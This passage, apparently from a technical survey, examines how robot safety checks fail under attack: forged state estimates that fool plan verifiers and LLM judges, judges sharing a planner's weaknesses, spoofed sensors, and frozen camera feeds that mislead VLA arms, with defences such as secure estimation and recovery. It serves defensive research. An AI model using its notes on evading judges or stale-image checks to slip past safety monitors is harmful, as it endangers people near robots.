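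G means "at all times", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The robot plans to fetch the blue box by driving down aisle 4, where a worker is kneeling. But an attacker has altered the state estimate to show the aisle as empty, so the verifier sets "person in aisle 4" to false, finds that the rule holds at every step, and approves the plan.

The verifier has correctly proved that the plan is safe in the estimated warehouse, and running it again would give the same answer. The plan is proved safe in the real warehouse only if the estimate matches it in every respect that the rules mention. *GARV* (2026), which presents a method for checking high-level robot plans, therefore calls its certificates "model-relative".

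Checking a robot's plan with formal logic still depends on an accurate description of the scene. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes how a system called RoboGuard uses a language model to turn safety rules into temporal logic for the current scene, then checks the plan against the result. Guardrails of this kind have cut unsafe executions from over 90% to under 2.5%, according to the survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026). But if the scene description is forged, RoboGuard could translate every rule correctly and still check the plan against the wrong scene.

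*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in a checker that predicts what will happen next. In this hypothetical scenario, someone puts a specially designed sticker near a glass door. The checker receives a false picture, predicts three seconds of clear space and approves a path into the door. The scenario builds on published attacks that used physical patches.

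The other layers do no better in aisle 4. The AI judge reads that the aisle is empty. The distance filter can't keep the robot away from a worker who is missing from the estimate. A fallback route to the parking bay may go through the same aisle.

One way to keep defences from all depending on the same component is to give one check its own sensor, such as a short-range scanner wired directly to the brakes. An attacker could fool that scanner too, but would have to compromise two components instead of one.

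### A judge that shares the planner's weakness

*PROTEA* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a robot's plan is safe. Such a judge can fail alongside the planner even when the state estimate is correct. Separating the judge from the planner helps if an attacker has tampered only with the planner. But if both run on the same model, wording that causes the planner to classify a dangerous action as harmless may have the same effect on the judge. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, warn that the planner and judge can have the same weakness if they share a model, a prompt style or a source of state information.

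Using a different model is better but may not be enough. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites findings that as models become more capable, their errors become more correlated, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks miss the same actions by software agents, using 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of these. Both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases if their errors were independent, but they did so in 5.2%. Fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% on their own, but pairing them with one such judge reduced the misses to 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. A less accurate check can therefore be the better addition if it makes different mistakes.

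This is good evidence for mixing different kinds of check, but it doesn't show that such a mixture withstands an attack. Nobody in Yang's tests adapted their actions to the checks, but an attacker who knew the rules could word a command to avoid them. The rules and the judges also read the same text. If a robot's checks all received the same forged scene, using different methods might not protect it.

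### Where researchers have put their defences

Liu, Guo and colleagues surveyed research on robots and similar systems that use foundation models, which are large, general-purpose AI models. They collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to 15 August 2026 and noted which parts of the system each covered. A record could count towards several parts, so the percentages don't add up to 100.

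| Part of the system | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 (50.0%) | 20 (32.8%) |
| World state, including position | 4 (6.9%) | 8 (13.1%) |
| Action interface | 29 (50.0%) | 46 (75.4%) |
| Middleware, networks and outside services | 6 (10.3%) | 2 (3.3%) |

The action interface is where a model's output becomes a command the robot can carry out. A check there can block a dangerous command whichever earlier part went wrong, but Liu, Guo and colleagues point out that it may not detect a forged world state. They also observe that researchers more often use the world state to make safety decisions than study how an attacker could corrupt it.

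These percentages are shares of papers, and researchers write papers about what is new and easy to measure. VLA models are popular, and attacks on a model's images or actions are fairly simple to score. The percentages don't measure risk, because they don't take into account how often attackers try each route, how many working robots are exposed or how well any of the defences work.

The 3.3% also partly reflects the survey's scope. Only three of its 61 defence records are general system-security work, so the count leaves out most conventional research on encryption, logins and network protection. However, most of the flaws that the Robotic Hacking Community assessed could be exploited over a network or from nearby, which is a reason not to find the small number of papers reassuring.

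The counts are more useful for finding where tested defences are scarce. For example, a designer may find that the plan verifier, the judge and the distance filter all depend on one ROS 2 message. Only two records cover protecting the route that message takes, compared with 46 on checking actions.

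## False sensors: estimation and recovery

Four of the warehouse robot's ten defences rely on the state estimate, so the estimate needs its own defence. A robot with enough spare sensors can work out its state even while some sensors give false readings. If it has too few, it can steer for a while by predicting its own motion.

### Three readings and a median

Suppose three sensors measure how far the robot's base has travelled along an aisle, and they read 10.0, 10.1 and 14.0 metres. The average is 11.4 metres, which is more than a metre from every reading. The middle reading, or median, is 10.1 metres.

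If one of three sensors is false, the median still lies within the range of the two true readings. The false reading can be the median only if it lies between them, and then it is about as accurate as they are.

An attacker who controls two of the three sensors can make them outvote the true one. If the true sensor reads 10.0 metres and the false ones read 14.0 and 14.1, the median is 14.0. A better voting rule would not help, because the same three readings would appear if the robot were at 14 metres and a single false sensor read 10.0.

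*Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors* (Ren, Mo and colleagues, 2019) proves that a trimmed mean is the best possible method for identical sensors measuring something that stays constant. The robot averages each sensor's readings over time, discards the q highest and q lowest averages, where q is the number of false sensors, and takes the mean of the rest. With three sensors and q = 1, only the median is left. The method is best in the sense that, under the worst attack, the chance of a large error shrinks as fast as possible as readings accumulate. Using the full history of readings instead of the averages would not improve on this.

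Ren and colleagues' proof assumes that the attacker sticks to the same q sensors. They warn that an attacker who can switch between sensors defeats their method and the earlier ones they reviewed.

### Why correcting an attack takes more sensors than detecting it

Most robots carry sensors that measure different things, so they can't simply take a median. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, use a standard model of this situation:

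x(t+1) = A x(t) + w(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + v(t) + a(t)

Here x is the state, such as position and speed, and A describes how it changes in one time step. The list y holds the readings of all p sensors, and C describes what each one measures. The term w stands for random disturbances, and v for sensor noise. The last term, a, is the attack, which is zero for every true sensor and can take any value for up to q false ones. The model leaves out the motor commands because the robot knows them and can subtract their effect.

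A state is observable from a group of sensors if their noise-free readings over a few time steps fit only one state. A lidar that measures position makes speed observable too, because two positions a second apart give the speed. A wheel-speed sensor doesn't make position observable, because it gives the same readings wherever the robot starts.

Two conditions follow from this model:

- To detect any attack on q sensors, the state must remain observable after removing any q sensors.
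- To recover the exact state, it must remain observable after removing any 2q sensors.

Both have short proofs if noise is ignored. For detection, suppose that removing some q sensors leaves the state unobservable. Then two different states, x and x′, produce identical readings on all the remaining sensors. When the robot is in x, an attacker who controls the other q sensors can make them report what they would report in x′. Every reading then fits x′, so the robot cannot detect the attack.

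Conversely, suppose the state stays observable without any q sensors, and all the readings, including the attacked ones, fit some state x′. At least p − q sensors are unattacked, and because the state is observable from them, their readings fit only the real state. So x′ is the real state, and the attack has not changed any readings. An attack that does change a reading must therefore produce a set of readings that fits no single state.

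The proof for recovery is similar:

1. Suppose that removing some 2q sensors leaves two states, x and x′, that look identical to all the others. Split the 2q sensors into group 1 and group 2, with q sensors in each.
2. In one scenario the robot is in x, and the attacker makes group 1 report the readings for x′.
3. In another scenario the robot is in x′, and the attacker makes group 2 report the readings for x.
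4. Both scenarios produce the same readings: group 1 fits x′, group 2 fits x, and the other sensors fit both. No program can give the right answer in both scenarios.

If the state stays observable after any 2q of the p sensors are removed, the robot can recover it by searching for a state that fits at least p − q sensors. The real state passes this test because at most q sensors are false. If a second state also passed, at least p − 2q sensors would fit both, since each state fails to fit at most q. But any p − 2q sensors are enough to determine the state, so the two states must be the same.

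Three position sensors can therefore correct one false sensor and detect two. If two could be false and the readings are 10.0, 14.0 and 14.1, the robot can tell that something is wrong but not which reading to trust. Mishra and colleagues point out that the same pattern holds for error-correcting codes in communications, where correcting a given number of errors takes more redundancy than detecting them.

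A robot's ability to withstand a false sensor depends on what the remaining sensors measure, as well as how many there are. Suppose a robot has one lidar and four wheel-speed sensors, and only the lidar is false. The other four can't observe position, so an attacker could shift every lidar reading by a metre without the robot detecting it, unless the robot also had its starting position and added up its wheel movements from there.

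### Noise and the cost of searching

With noise, even true sensors disagree slightly, so the robot must tell noise from an attack. Mishra and colleagues use Kalman filters, which combine a motion model with noisy readings. They run one filter on each possible group of p − q sensors and check, over a long period, whether the readings differ from the filter's predictions by more than noise would explain. The robot uses the first group that passes. That group may still contain a false sensor, but with high probability its false readings add very little to the error.

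They also proved a limit that no method can beat:

worst-case average squared error ≥ error using the least informative p − q sensors

The attacker can reach this limit by making the q most valuable sensors report zero. Even if the estimator identified every false sensor, it could use only the others. Suppose a robot has a lidar with a typical error of 0.1 metres and two independent position sensors with typical errors of 0.3 metres. Weighting all three by accuracy gives a typical error of 0.09 metres for a single set of readings. Without the lidar, the error is 0.21 metres, so a robot that must tolerate any one false sensor should be designed to operate safely with that error.

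If the 2q condition holds and there are enough readings, the search gets as close to this limit as the designer wants. This can take too long for a moving robot. Ren and colleagues object that the method gives no estimate until the checks are finished.

The number of groups to check also grows quickly. Two false sensors among five give 10 possible groups, but 10 among 40 give about 848 million. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) proves that finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the readings is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof shows that a fast algorithm could also find the solution with the fewest non-zero entries to any set of linear equations, which is known to be NP-hard. Checking how many sensors a design can lose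 is also hard in general.

The problem is easier if at least 2q + 1 sensors can each observe every one of the system's basic patterns of motion, because it then splits into smaller problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Mishra and colleagues speed up the general search by learning from each failed guess. With three sensors there are eight combinations of true and false, and working out that a particular sensor must be false rules out four of them at once instead of one. A single robot with a handful of sensors can probably check every group anyway.

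### Two apparent exceptions

The 2q condition implies that fewer than half of the sensors can be false. Two recent methods seem to do better.

*Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (Niazi, Chong and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that tolerates up to p − 1 false sensors. It computes regions that may contain the state, whereas other methods give a single point. The algorithm works out every state the system could have reached since the last step and, for each sensor, keeps the part of that region that fits the reading. It then takes groups of sensors small enough that at least one group contains only true sensors. It finds where the regions within each group overlap and keeps all the overlaps, one of which always contains the real state.

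In one of their examples, the real state is 4 and the algorithm predicts a value between −20 and 20. The true sensor narrows this to between 3.83 and 4.03. Two false sensors point to values around −6, which the prediction also allows. The result is two intervals:

−6.12 to −5.90, or 3.83 to 4.03

The method can't determine which interval is right, so it is consistent with the proof. Two small intervals can still be useful. If they represented possible positions in an aisle, the robot could keep driving if the way ahead was clear from both, and stop otherwise. When only one sensor is false, the algorithm can require pairs of sensors to agree, and it then returns a single interval from 3.88 to 4.03.

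This guarantee also requires the designer to know firm limits on the noise and a region that contains the starting state. The state must be observable from any group of sensors of the size the algorithm uses, so tolerating p − 1 false sensors requires every sensor to be able to observe the whole state by itself. Unlike the methods above, this one allows the attacker to target different sensors from one step to the next.

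Niazi and colleagues acknowledge that a careful attack can make the number of regions grow exponentially, and they suggest merging regions to limit this. They also argue that an attacker can inject only small errors, because the algorithm discards large ones. This is less reassuring for a moving robot, because errors in its position do not fade over time. In their example, old errors fade because the state shrinks to a tenth of its value at each step. If a robot's noise limits allow 0.1 metres of unexplained movement per step, at ten steps a second, two false sensors could move a false region 10 metres in ten seconds without the algorithm discarding it.

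Their comparison with other methods also overstates their method's advantage. They list an error of 0.045 for their own method and 1,600.08 for a rival, but 0.045 is the error in one worked example, while 1,600.08 comes from a worst-case formula.

The other apparent exception is *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (Liu, 2025), which argues that a robot can recover its exact state when more than half its sensors are false. Liu computes a candidate state from each group of sensors that could be the true ones. If the state stays observable after removing any q sensors, one candidate must be correct. Liu offers two ways to identify it. One looks for a value that several groups produce, which requires the state to stay observable after removing at least one more sensor. The other looks for a candidate that stays consistent with the equations of motion from step to step.

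In Liu's main example, four of the six sensors give false readings. Six groups produce six candidate states. Two match each other and the real state, and the other four all differ. The method works here because the false readings are inconsistent with one another. They include numbers near 2,000 and 3,000 and waves unrelated to one another.

Liu concludes that an attacker would find it very hard to prevent recovery, because this would require exact knowledge of the system and carefully matched false readings. This seems too optimistic, since the attacker in the three-sensor example only had to add about 4 metres to two position readings. Readings shifted by a constant amount still satisfy the equations of motion at every step, because a robot four metres further along the aisle would move in the same way. Liu's method also assumes no noise and a fixed set of false sensors.

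| Method | False sensors tolerated | Result | Main added assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Fewer than half | One value | Identical sensors, constant state, same sensors attacked throughout |
| Search over groups | q, if the 2q condition holds | One state | Known noise statistics, same sensors attacked throughout, enough time |
| Set-based estimation | Up to p − 1 | One or more regions | Firm noise limits, known starting region, state observable from few sensors |
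| Liu's reconstruction | Can exceed half | A list, or one state if the false readings don't match | No noise, same sensors attacked throughout |

All four rely on known equations that relate the sensors to the state. A neural network that fuses the sensors internally has no such equations to check.

### Replacing a false sensor with a prediction

Many robots don't have enough sensors for any of this. All six vehicles in the tests of Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, had only one GPS receiver. Most had three gyroscopes, but the same loud noise can disturb all three, so the tests assumed that an attack on one type of sensor affected every sensor of that type. (A false GPS signal can reach a whole swarm of drones in the same way.)

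Once a detector raises an alarm, such a robot can predict its state from its last trusted estimate x̂ and the commands u it has sent to its motors:

x̂(t+1) = f(x̂(t), u(t))

The function f is a model of how the vehicle moves, which engineers fit to recorded drives or flights. An attacker who controls only the sensors can't directly change f or the saved estimate, but false readings can corrupt the estimate if the alarm comes too late.

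Designers have used predictions in different ways. PID-Piper, published in 2021 by some of the same researchers, uses a machine-learning model to produce motor commands that remain reliable under attack. An earlier method by Zhang and colleagues, labelled LQR-O in the tests, treats every sensor as compromised and disconnects them all. In one test, an attacker falsified a drone's GPS and accelerometer during take-off. LQR-O also disconnected the three types of sensor that were still accurate, calculated that the drone was still below its 10-metre target, and sent it up to 18 metres.

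DeLorean, Dash and colleagues' system, is designed to disconnect only the false sensors. It tracks how much each part of the state estimate, such as height or turning speed, changes between time steps. The limit for each part is the median change during attack-free trips plus three standard deviations. If a part exceeds its limit in two successive comparisons, DeLorean treats the corresponding sensors as false. It replaces their contribution with predictions and keeps using the other sensors.

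The table shows how often simulated vehicles finished within 10 metres of their destination.

| Sensor types attacked | PID-Piper | LQR-O | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 (all) | 0% | 82% | 82% |

PID-Piper works very well when one type of sensor is false but is nearly useless when two are, a weakness that testing only single-sensor attacks would not reveal. DeLorean's performance declines gradually as more types are attacked. Once every sensor is false, it performs exactly like LQR-O because it has no true sensors left to use. On three real drones and a ground rover, DeLorean succeeded in every mission with up to three sensor types attacked and in 80% of missions with all five attacked.

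The diagnosis identified the right sensors in 95% of simulated attacks. Three simpler methods, which compare readings with predictions, did so in 56% to 63%. The diagnosis also raised fewer false alarms in wind, one compared with three or four, but each method was tested on only 20 missions.

These results are encouraging, but the researchers simulated the attacks in software by adding errors to the readings, and there were no obstacles in the way. They also ran the PID-Piper and LQR-O tests themselves. They did try three attacks designed to exploit DeLorean's reliance on saved states. A slowly growing error went undetected long enough to corrupt those states and push a simulated drone 3.3 metres off course, but the drone still recovered.

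### Recovering without breaking the rules

A recovery method can prevent a crash and still leave a drone flying dangerously. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) tested an earlier learned recovery method on a simulated drone circling at 30 metres, with orders to stay above 25. When an attack on the gyroscope sent the drone into a dive, the method prevented a crash but then kept the drone flying at 15 metres. That may not matter over open ground, but the minimum height could be there to keep the drone above trees and buildings.

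SpecGuard is a neural network trained to recover while following such rules. It uses 12 rules on matters such as height, speed, distance from obstacles and forbidden areas, written in a form of temporal logic that handles measured quantities. During training, the network earned graded rewards based on how well it followed each rule, so it could learn to turn away from an obstacle before getting too close. Without an attack, a version trained with pass-or-fail rewards broke rules about 25% of the time, while the version trained with graded rewards broke none. SpecGuard then trained against a simulated attacker that earned a reward whenever SpecGuard failed.

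In simulated missions with an obvious attack on one sensor, SpecGuard reached its destination 92% of the time, and the attacks caused 13.5% of the rule violations they were meant to cause. The five older methods succeeded in 37.5% to 46% of missions, with violation rates of 67% to 79%. SpecGuard had no collisions, even in the missions it failed, while most of the older methods' failures ended in collisions.

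DeLorean's success rate here was about 46%, compared with an average of 94% in its own simulated tests. The new tests included obstacles and counted a mission as successful only if the vehicle finished within 5 metres of its destination, instead of 10. The two percentages can't be compared directly, and a recovery rate can mislead when it is quoted without the researchers' definition of success.

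| | PID-Piper | DeLorean | SpecGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success within 10 m, no obstacles, three sensor types false | 0% | 100% | Not tested |
| Success within 5 m, obstacles, gradual attack on one sensor | 40% | 43% | 90% |
| Extra processor time | 6.4% | 5.5–9.2% | 13.7–15.3% |

DeLorean used about 0.5 megabytes of memory, and its recovery manoeuvres and delays raised battery use by 14% to 22% under attack. In tests of SpecGuard on a real drone and a real rover, with 20 missions each, the drone succeeded in 90% of its missions and the rover in all of them, with no collisions.

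SpecGuard mainly addresses attacks on a single sensor. Attacking the GPS and gyroscope together raised its violation rate to 24%. It also depends on PID-Piper's attack detector and on DeLorean's diagnosis and state predictions, so a missed alarm or a wrong diagnosis could undermine it. When Dash and colleagues trained SpecGuard without the state predictions, its violation rate rose to 68%, so better steering can't make up for a poor estimate. Keeping the predictions but returning control to the vehicle's ordinary controller gave a rate of 60%, so SpecGuard needs both the predictions and its own controller.

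### How long a robot can rely on prediction

Every prediction starts from the one before it, so errors accumulate. Random disturbances add uncertainty at each step, and without a true reading nothing removes it. Constant errors in the model are often worse:

error from a constant speed error e = e × t

error from a constant acceleration error b = ½ × b × t²

If a hovering drone's estimate of its own tilt is wrong by one degree, gravity produces a sideways acceleration of about 0.17 metres per second squared that the prediction leaves out. Ignoring air resistance, the position error passes 5 metres in under 8 seconds and 10 metres in about 11. It is therefore very important to keep the sensors that still work, since a true GPS reading would correct the position error and a true gyroscope would help to keep the tilt error small.

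A wheeled robot has longer to find a true reading. If the warehouse robot's model misjudges its speed by 2%, and the robot has half a metre to spare on each side of its predicted position, it can travel 25 metres before the error uses up that margin. This takes about 17 seconds at 1.5 metres per second and 83 seconds at 0.3. Slowing down gives the robot more time, but it can still travel only 25 metres.

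The attacks in DeLorean's illustrated flights lasted 20 to 30 seconds. DeLorean assumes that an attacker's equipment has a range of 200 metres, so a drone flying straight through at 10 metres per second would leave that range within 40 seconds. An attacker who followed the drone could attack for much longer, and a high success rate against short attacks doesn't show that the drone would cope with a longer one.

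Late detection leaves less time for recovery. In the tests, a gradual attack on GPS could go unnoticed for 15 to 18 seconds. DeLorean therefore saves trusted states in blocks of 15 to 18.5 seconds and discards the current block when an alarm sounds. This removes most of the corrupted data, but the last trusted state may be more than 15 seconds old, and the system has to predict what has happened since. A shorter block would provide a more recent starting point but increase the risk that the attacker had already corrupted it.

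Designers should therefore set a deadline for recovery. They can estimate when the prediction error will exceed the free space around the robot, then have the robot start its manoeuvre early enough to reach a minimum-risk condition before that time. A drone, for example, may need to land while it can still choose where. Dash and colleagues warn that landing as soon as an alarm sounds can put a drone down in a dangerous place or in the attacker's hands, so it may be safer to fly briefly on predictions first.

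## Learned robot policies with one corrupted input

The warehouse robot's arm also relies on several sensors, but the VLA model that moves it has no equations that could expose a false reading. Training determines how much each of the model's inputs matters. Because all the inputs in ordinary training data are good, ordinary training does little to teach the model to fall back on its good inputs when one goes bad.

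### Why a second sensor may not help

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, showed the problem with a model simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose a camera and a lidar both measure some quantity z, and the right answer is 10 × z. The model multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results:

answer = g₁ × z(camera) + g₂ × z(lidar)

Any two weights that add up to 10 give perfect answers while both sensors are accurate, so clean data can't show whether a model's weights are 5 and 5 or 1 and 9. If the lidar's measurement is off by 0.2, the answer is wrong by 1.0 when the lidar's weight is 5 and by 1.8 when it is 9.

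Equal weights limit the effect of noise but not of an attack, because an attacker can make the lidar wrong by 20 instead of 0.2. The model behaves like the average of three readings in the aisle, which one false reading could shift by any amount.

Kim and Ghosh then tested a neural network that finds cars using a camera and a lidar, adding random noise to one input at a time. Its accuracy score on the easiest cars fell from 76% to 47% when the noise was in the more damaging input. They retrained it alternately on clean and noisy data, each time correcting it for whichever noisy input hurt it more. This raised the score under noise to 72%, with almost no loss on clean data. Training with noise in both inputs at once raised it only to 62%, so the training has to include cases where only one sensor is bad.

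### Finding the odd one out

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested deliberate attacks. One of the networks it tested detects cars from a camera picture, a lidar depth map and a depth map computed from stereo cameras. Changing a single input by at most 16 of 256 brightness levels ruined the network's performance, even though the other two inputs were correct.

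Their defence works as follows:

1. A separate network turns each input into a list of numbers, called features.
2. An "odd-one-out" network compares the three lists and outputs four probabilities: one for each input being false, and one for all three being true.
3. Four small networks each combine the features. Three of them leave out one input, and the other uses everything.
4. The system adds up the four results, weighted by the four probabilities.

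If the odd-one-out network gives a 95% probability that the camera picture is false, the result computed without the camera gets 95% of the weight. Yang and colleagues trained these added parts on attacks designed against the whole system, including the defence, and tested them against attacks designed with the same knowledge. The table shows scores for detecting cars.

| Input attacked | Standard network | With the defence | Trained without that input |
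|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 90.6% | – |
| Camera picture | 14.3% | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Lidar depth map | 1.6% | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Stereo depth map | 3.6% | 89.8% | 92.8% |

The defence comes close to the last column, which is roughly the best result it could achieve. It did less well at recognising actions in kitchen videos from pictures, motion and sound. Attacks on one input cut a standard network's accuracy at naming the verb from 59% to almost zero. The defended network scored 47% to 49% under attack, compared with 62% on clean clips. Its odd-one-out network also wrongly flagged a true input in a third of the clean clips. Yang and colleagues point out that the car's inputs overlap heavily, while the sound of a kitchen may have little in common with the picture, which makes a false input harder to identify.

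The method needs at least three inputs and assumes that only one is false, for the same reason that a vote needs three lidars. It also needs inputs that a single attack can't corrupt together. The car's colour picture and stereo depth map both come from cameras, so a printed pattern on the road might corrupt both. Yang and colleagues instead altered the data digitally, one input at a time.

A robot arm's sensors overlap less than a car's. The wrist camera shows the box in detail, the scene camera shows it from a distance, and the joint sensors provide no information about it.

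### A black picture and a frozen one

Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, measured how two VLA models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T, behave when one of their two cameras fails. The models performed simulated tabletop tasks, such as moving a bowl onto a plate, from the widely used LIBERO benchmark. In a blackout, the model received a black image from the failed camera. In a freeze, it kept receiving the image from the moment the fault began. Suh and colleagues studied these as faults, but an attacker who controlled a camera's connection could cause either one.

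Each model was trained both with and without proprioception. The table shows how often each version completed its task when one camera had a fault from the start and the other kept working. Each figure is based on 450 attempts.

| Fault | π0.5 with joint readings | π0.5 without | GR00T with joint readings | GR00T without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 94.4% | 98.7% | 97.1% |
| Scene black | 28.9% | 9.1% | 51.6% | 34.4% |
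| Scene frozen | 5.8% | 0.2% | 9.3% | 5.1% |
| Wrist black | 13.1% | 1.8% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| Wrist frozen | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The working camera was rarely enough to complete the task. Proprioception made a large difference under a blackout and very little under a freeze.

Suh and colleagues tested what each camera contributes by hiding particular things from one camera at a time. When they hid the objects from the wrist camera, success fell to between 0% and 2.7%, even though the scene camera still showed every object. Giving the policies joint readings didn't help. When they hid the arm and the palm of the gripper from the scene camera, π0.5 succeeded 19% of the time without joint readings and 63% of the time with them, so these readings can make up for a missing view of the robot.

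In another test, which is closer to an attack, they shifted the target 3 centimetres in one camera's image and left the other camera's image unchanged. When the gripper was within 6 centimetres of the target, a false image from the wrist camera typically moved π0.5's command 87% of the way towards the false position, while a false image from the scene camera moved it 3%. For GR00T, the figures were 91% and 4%.

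At close range, then, both models rely mostly on the wrist camera rather than averaging the two cameras. An attacker who controlled the wrist image would largely determine where the gripper closed, and an accurate scene image would barely correct it. The film on the scene camera, described earlier, might have little effect at that range, though it could still mislead the arm during its approach. These results come from commands that Suh and colleagues computed but did not carry out, so a moving arm might behave differently.

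### What a failed attempt does to its surroundings

A robot that fails by hovering over a tabletop is much less worrying than one that fails by sweeping everything off it. Suh and colleagues recorded how the robot failed separately from whether it succeeded. The table covers π0.5 with joint readings on one group of tasks, with the fault present from the start and 150 attempts per row.

| Fault | Task done | Other objects moved | Sustained high force | Joint over its speed limit |
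|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scene black | 23.3% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Scene frozen | 2.7% | 39.3% | 36.7% | 85.3% |
| Wrist black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrist frozen | 0.0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% |

"Moved" means displaced by more than 2 centimetres. "Sustained high force" means more than 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kilograms, for roughly a quarter of a second. Attempts usually failed with either wrist-camera fault, but the arm disturbed its surroundings eight times as often when the picture was frozen as when it was black. In a similar pattern, GR00T's joints exceeded their speed limits in 3.3% of attempts with a black wrist picture and 82% with a frozen one.

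Over roughly the first five seconds, π0.5 moved other objects in 23.3% of attempts with a frozen wrist-camera image and 2.0% with a black one. So the gap isn't explained by failed attempts lasting longer than successful ones and giving the arm more time to hit things.

The arm's commands suggest why a stale input can be worse than a missing one. For the first 20 steps after the wrist picture froze, they pointed in almost exactly the same direction as in a normal run, but between steps 50 and 79 their direction bore almost no relation to the normal one. The frozen picture still showed the gripper short of its target, so the model probably kept commanding an approach that the arm had already made. A black picture contains no such false information.

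One exception was that the versions without joint readings often dropped what they were holding when the wrist picture went black after the gripper had closed. This happened in 29% of attempts for π0.5 and 43% for GR00T, compared with 7% for both when the picture froze and still showed a closed gripper. The versions with joint readings showed almost no difference between black and frozen pictures.

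Suh and colleagues repeated the test with π0.5 on a real WidowX arm, which had to put a block in a bowl. When the policy received joint readings, the arm succeeded in all ten trials with both cameras working, nine with a black scene-camera image and five with a frozen one. It failed every trial when the wrist camera had either fault. In two of the nine successes with a black scene-camera image, the arm also touched something it shouldn't have, which the success rate doesn't show. Without joint readings, it failed every trial with a scene-camera fault.

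Unlike the simulated arm, the real arm did not consistently move closer to its joint limits when the picture froze. This may be partly because its controller restricted the size of each step and kept the joints inside soft limits. If so, simple limits outside the model prevented some of the damage.

### Training for a missing camera

An obvious remedy is to train the model on corrupted inputs. Suh and colleagues blacked out the scene camera in 20% of π0.5's training examples, which raised success with a black scene image from 22% to 94%. Success with a frozen scene image also rose, from 3% to 53%, although the training included no frozen images. Doing the same for the wrist camera raised success from 21% to 73% under a blackout and from 0% to 30% under a freeze.

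However, training with blackouts on one camera did not help the model cope when the other failed. A model trained with blackouts divided between the two cameras coped well with black pictures from either, but it succeeded only 13% of the time with a frozen scene picture and 9% with a frozen wrist picture. This may be because a model trained to lose one particular camera learns to rely on it less, whereas a model trained to lose either learns to react to blackness, which a frozen picture doesn't have.

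Some of the gains in success came with more contact. In the version of π0.5 without joint readings, wrist-blackout training reduced the share of steps in which joints exceeded their speed limits during a freeze from 2.9% to 0.4%. But the arm touched the wrong objects in 10% of steps instead of 6%, and it still never completed the task.

Suh and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no retraining. When a picture failed, they replaced the features the model computes from it with the average features of many normal pictures. With a black scene picture, this raised success from 23% to 65%, but the share of attempts in which the arm moved other objects also rose, from 7% to 13%. They suggest that the blackout had suppressed movement, and that the model then acted on the average features as though they came from a real picture. When the wrist picture went black during a grasp, the replacement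 cut success from 77% to 51%.

Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, tried to stop the model from depending on vision so heavily in the first place. Their model has three kinds of input: pictures, an instruction and motor currents. During training, they measured the share p of the network's attention that went to each kind. They then blanked out whichever kind had the largest share, in up to 60% of training examples. They also changed the quantity that training minimises:

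loss = task error − 0.001 × H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when each kind of input gets a third of the attention, so training rewards balance. Vision dominated with ordinary training, but with the new method the final shares were 37% for vision, 34% for motor currents and 29% for the instruction.

The method was tested on a real two-armed robot with six tasks, such as folding a towel and pulling out a plug. Each time the model planned its next stretch of movement, it had a 10% chance of receiving no pictures.

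| Training | All inputs working | Vision cut out at random |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Targeted dropout | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Random dropout | 4 of 30 | Not tested |

Keeping all 15 successes is a strong result on real hardware, but there were only five trials per task, and the total stayed the same because gains offset losses. Independence from vision also made the robot worse at closing a zipper. It failed every time, even with working cameras, while the robot with ordinary training succeeded in three of five trials.

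In Shikada and colleagues' tests, random dropout did badly even when no input was missing. But Suh and colleagues' π0.5 still had a 94% success rate on clean images after training with one camera or the other blacked out at random, so random blackouts don't always ruin a model. Shikada and colleagues removed a whole type of input, far more often, and their random version also left out the entropy term.

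They did not test a long loss of vision. More importantly for an attack, their method prepares a model for missing images but cannot detect false ones.

A more drastic approach is to stop using live pictures once the task has begun. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (Ismkhan and Bouchahcia, 2026) describes a method that estimates the features of a missing picture from stored human demonstrations, chooses the most relevant demonstrations, and replays their movements. With one camera absent, the simulated robot succeeded in 44% to 73% of attempts, while one of the rival models, trained with dropout, succeeded in at most 4%. But because the robot doesn't look again after it starts, it would not react if someone reached into its path.

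### Turning a stale picture into a missing one

If models perform better with missing pictures than with stale ones, a robot should detect stale pictures and discard them. Suh and colleagues' replacement method activates when a picture is entirely black or exactly repeats the previous one. This check is adequate for a broken cable, but an attacker could evade it by slightly altering each replayed picture.

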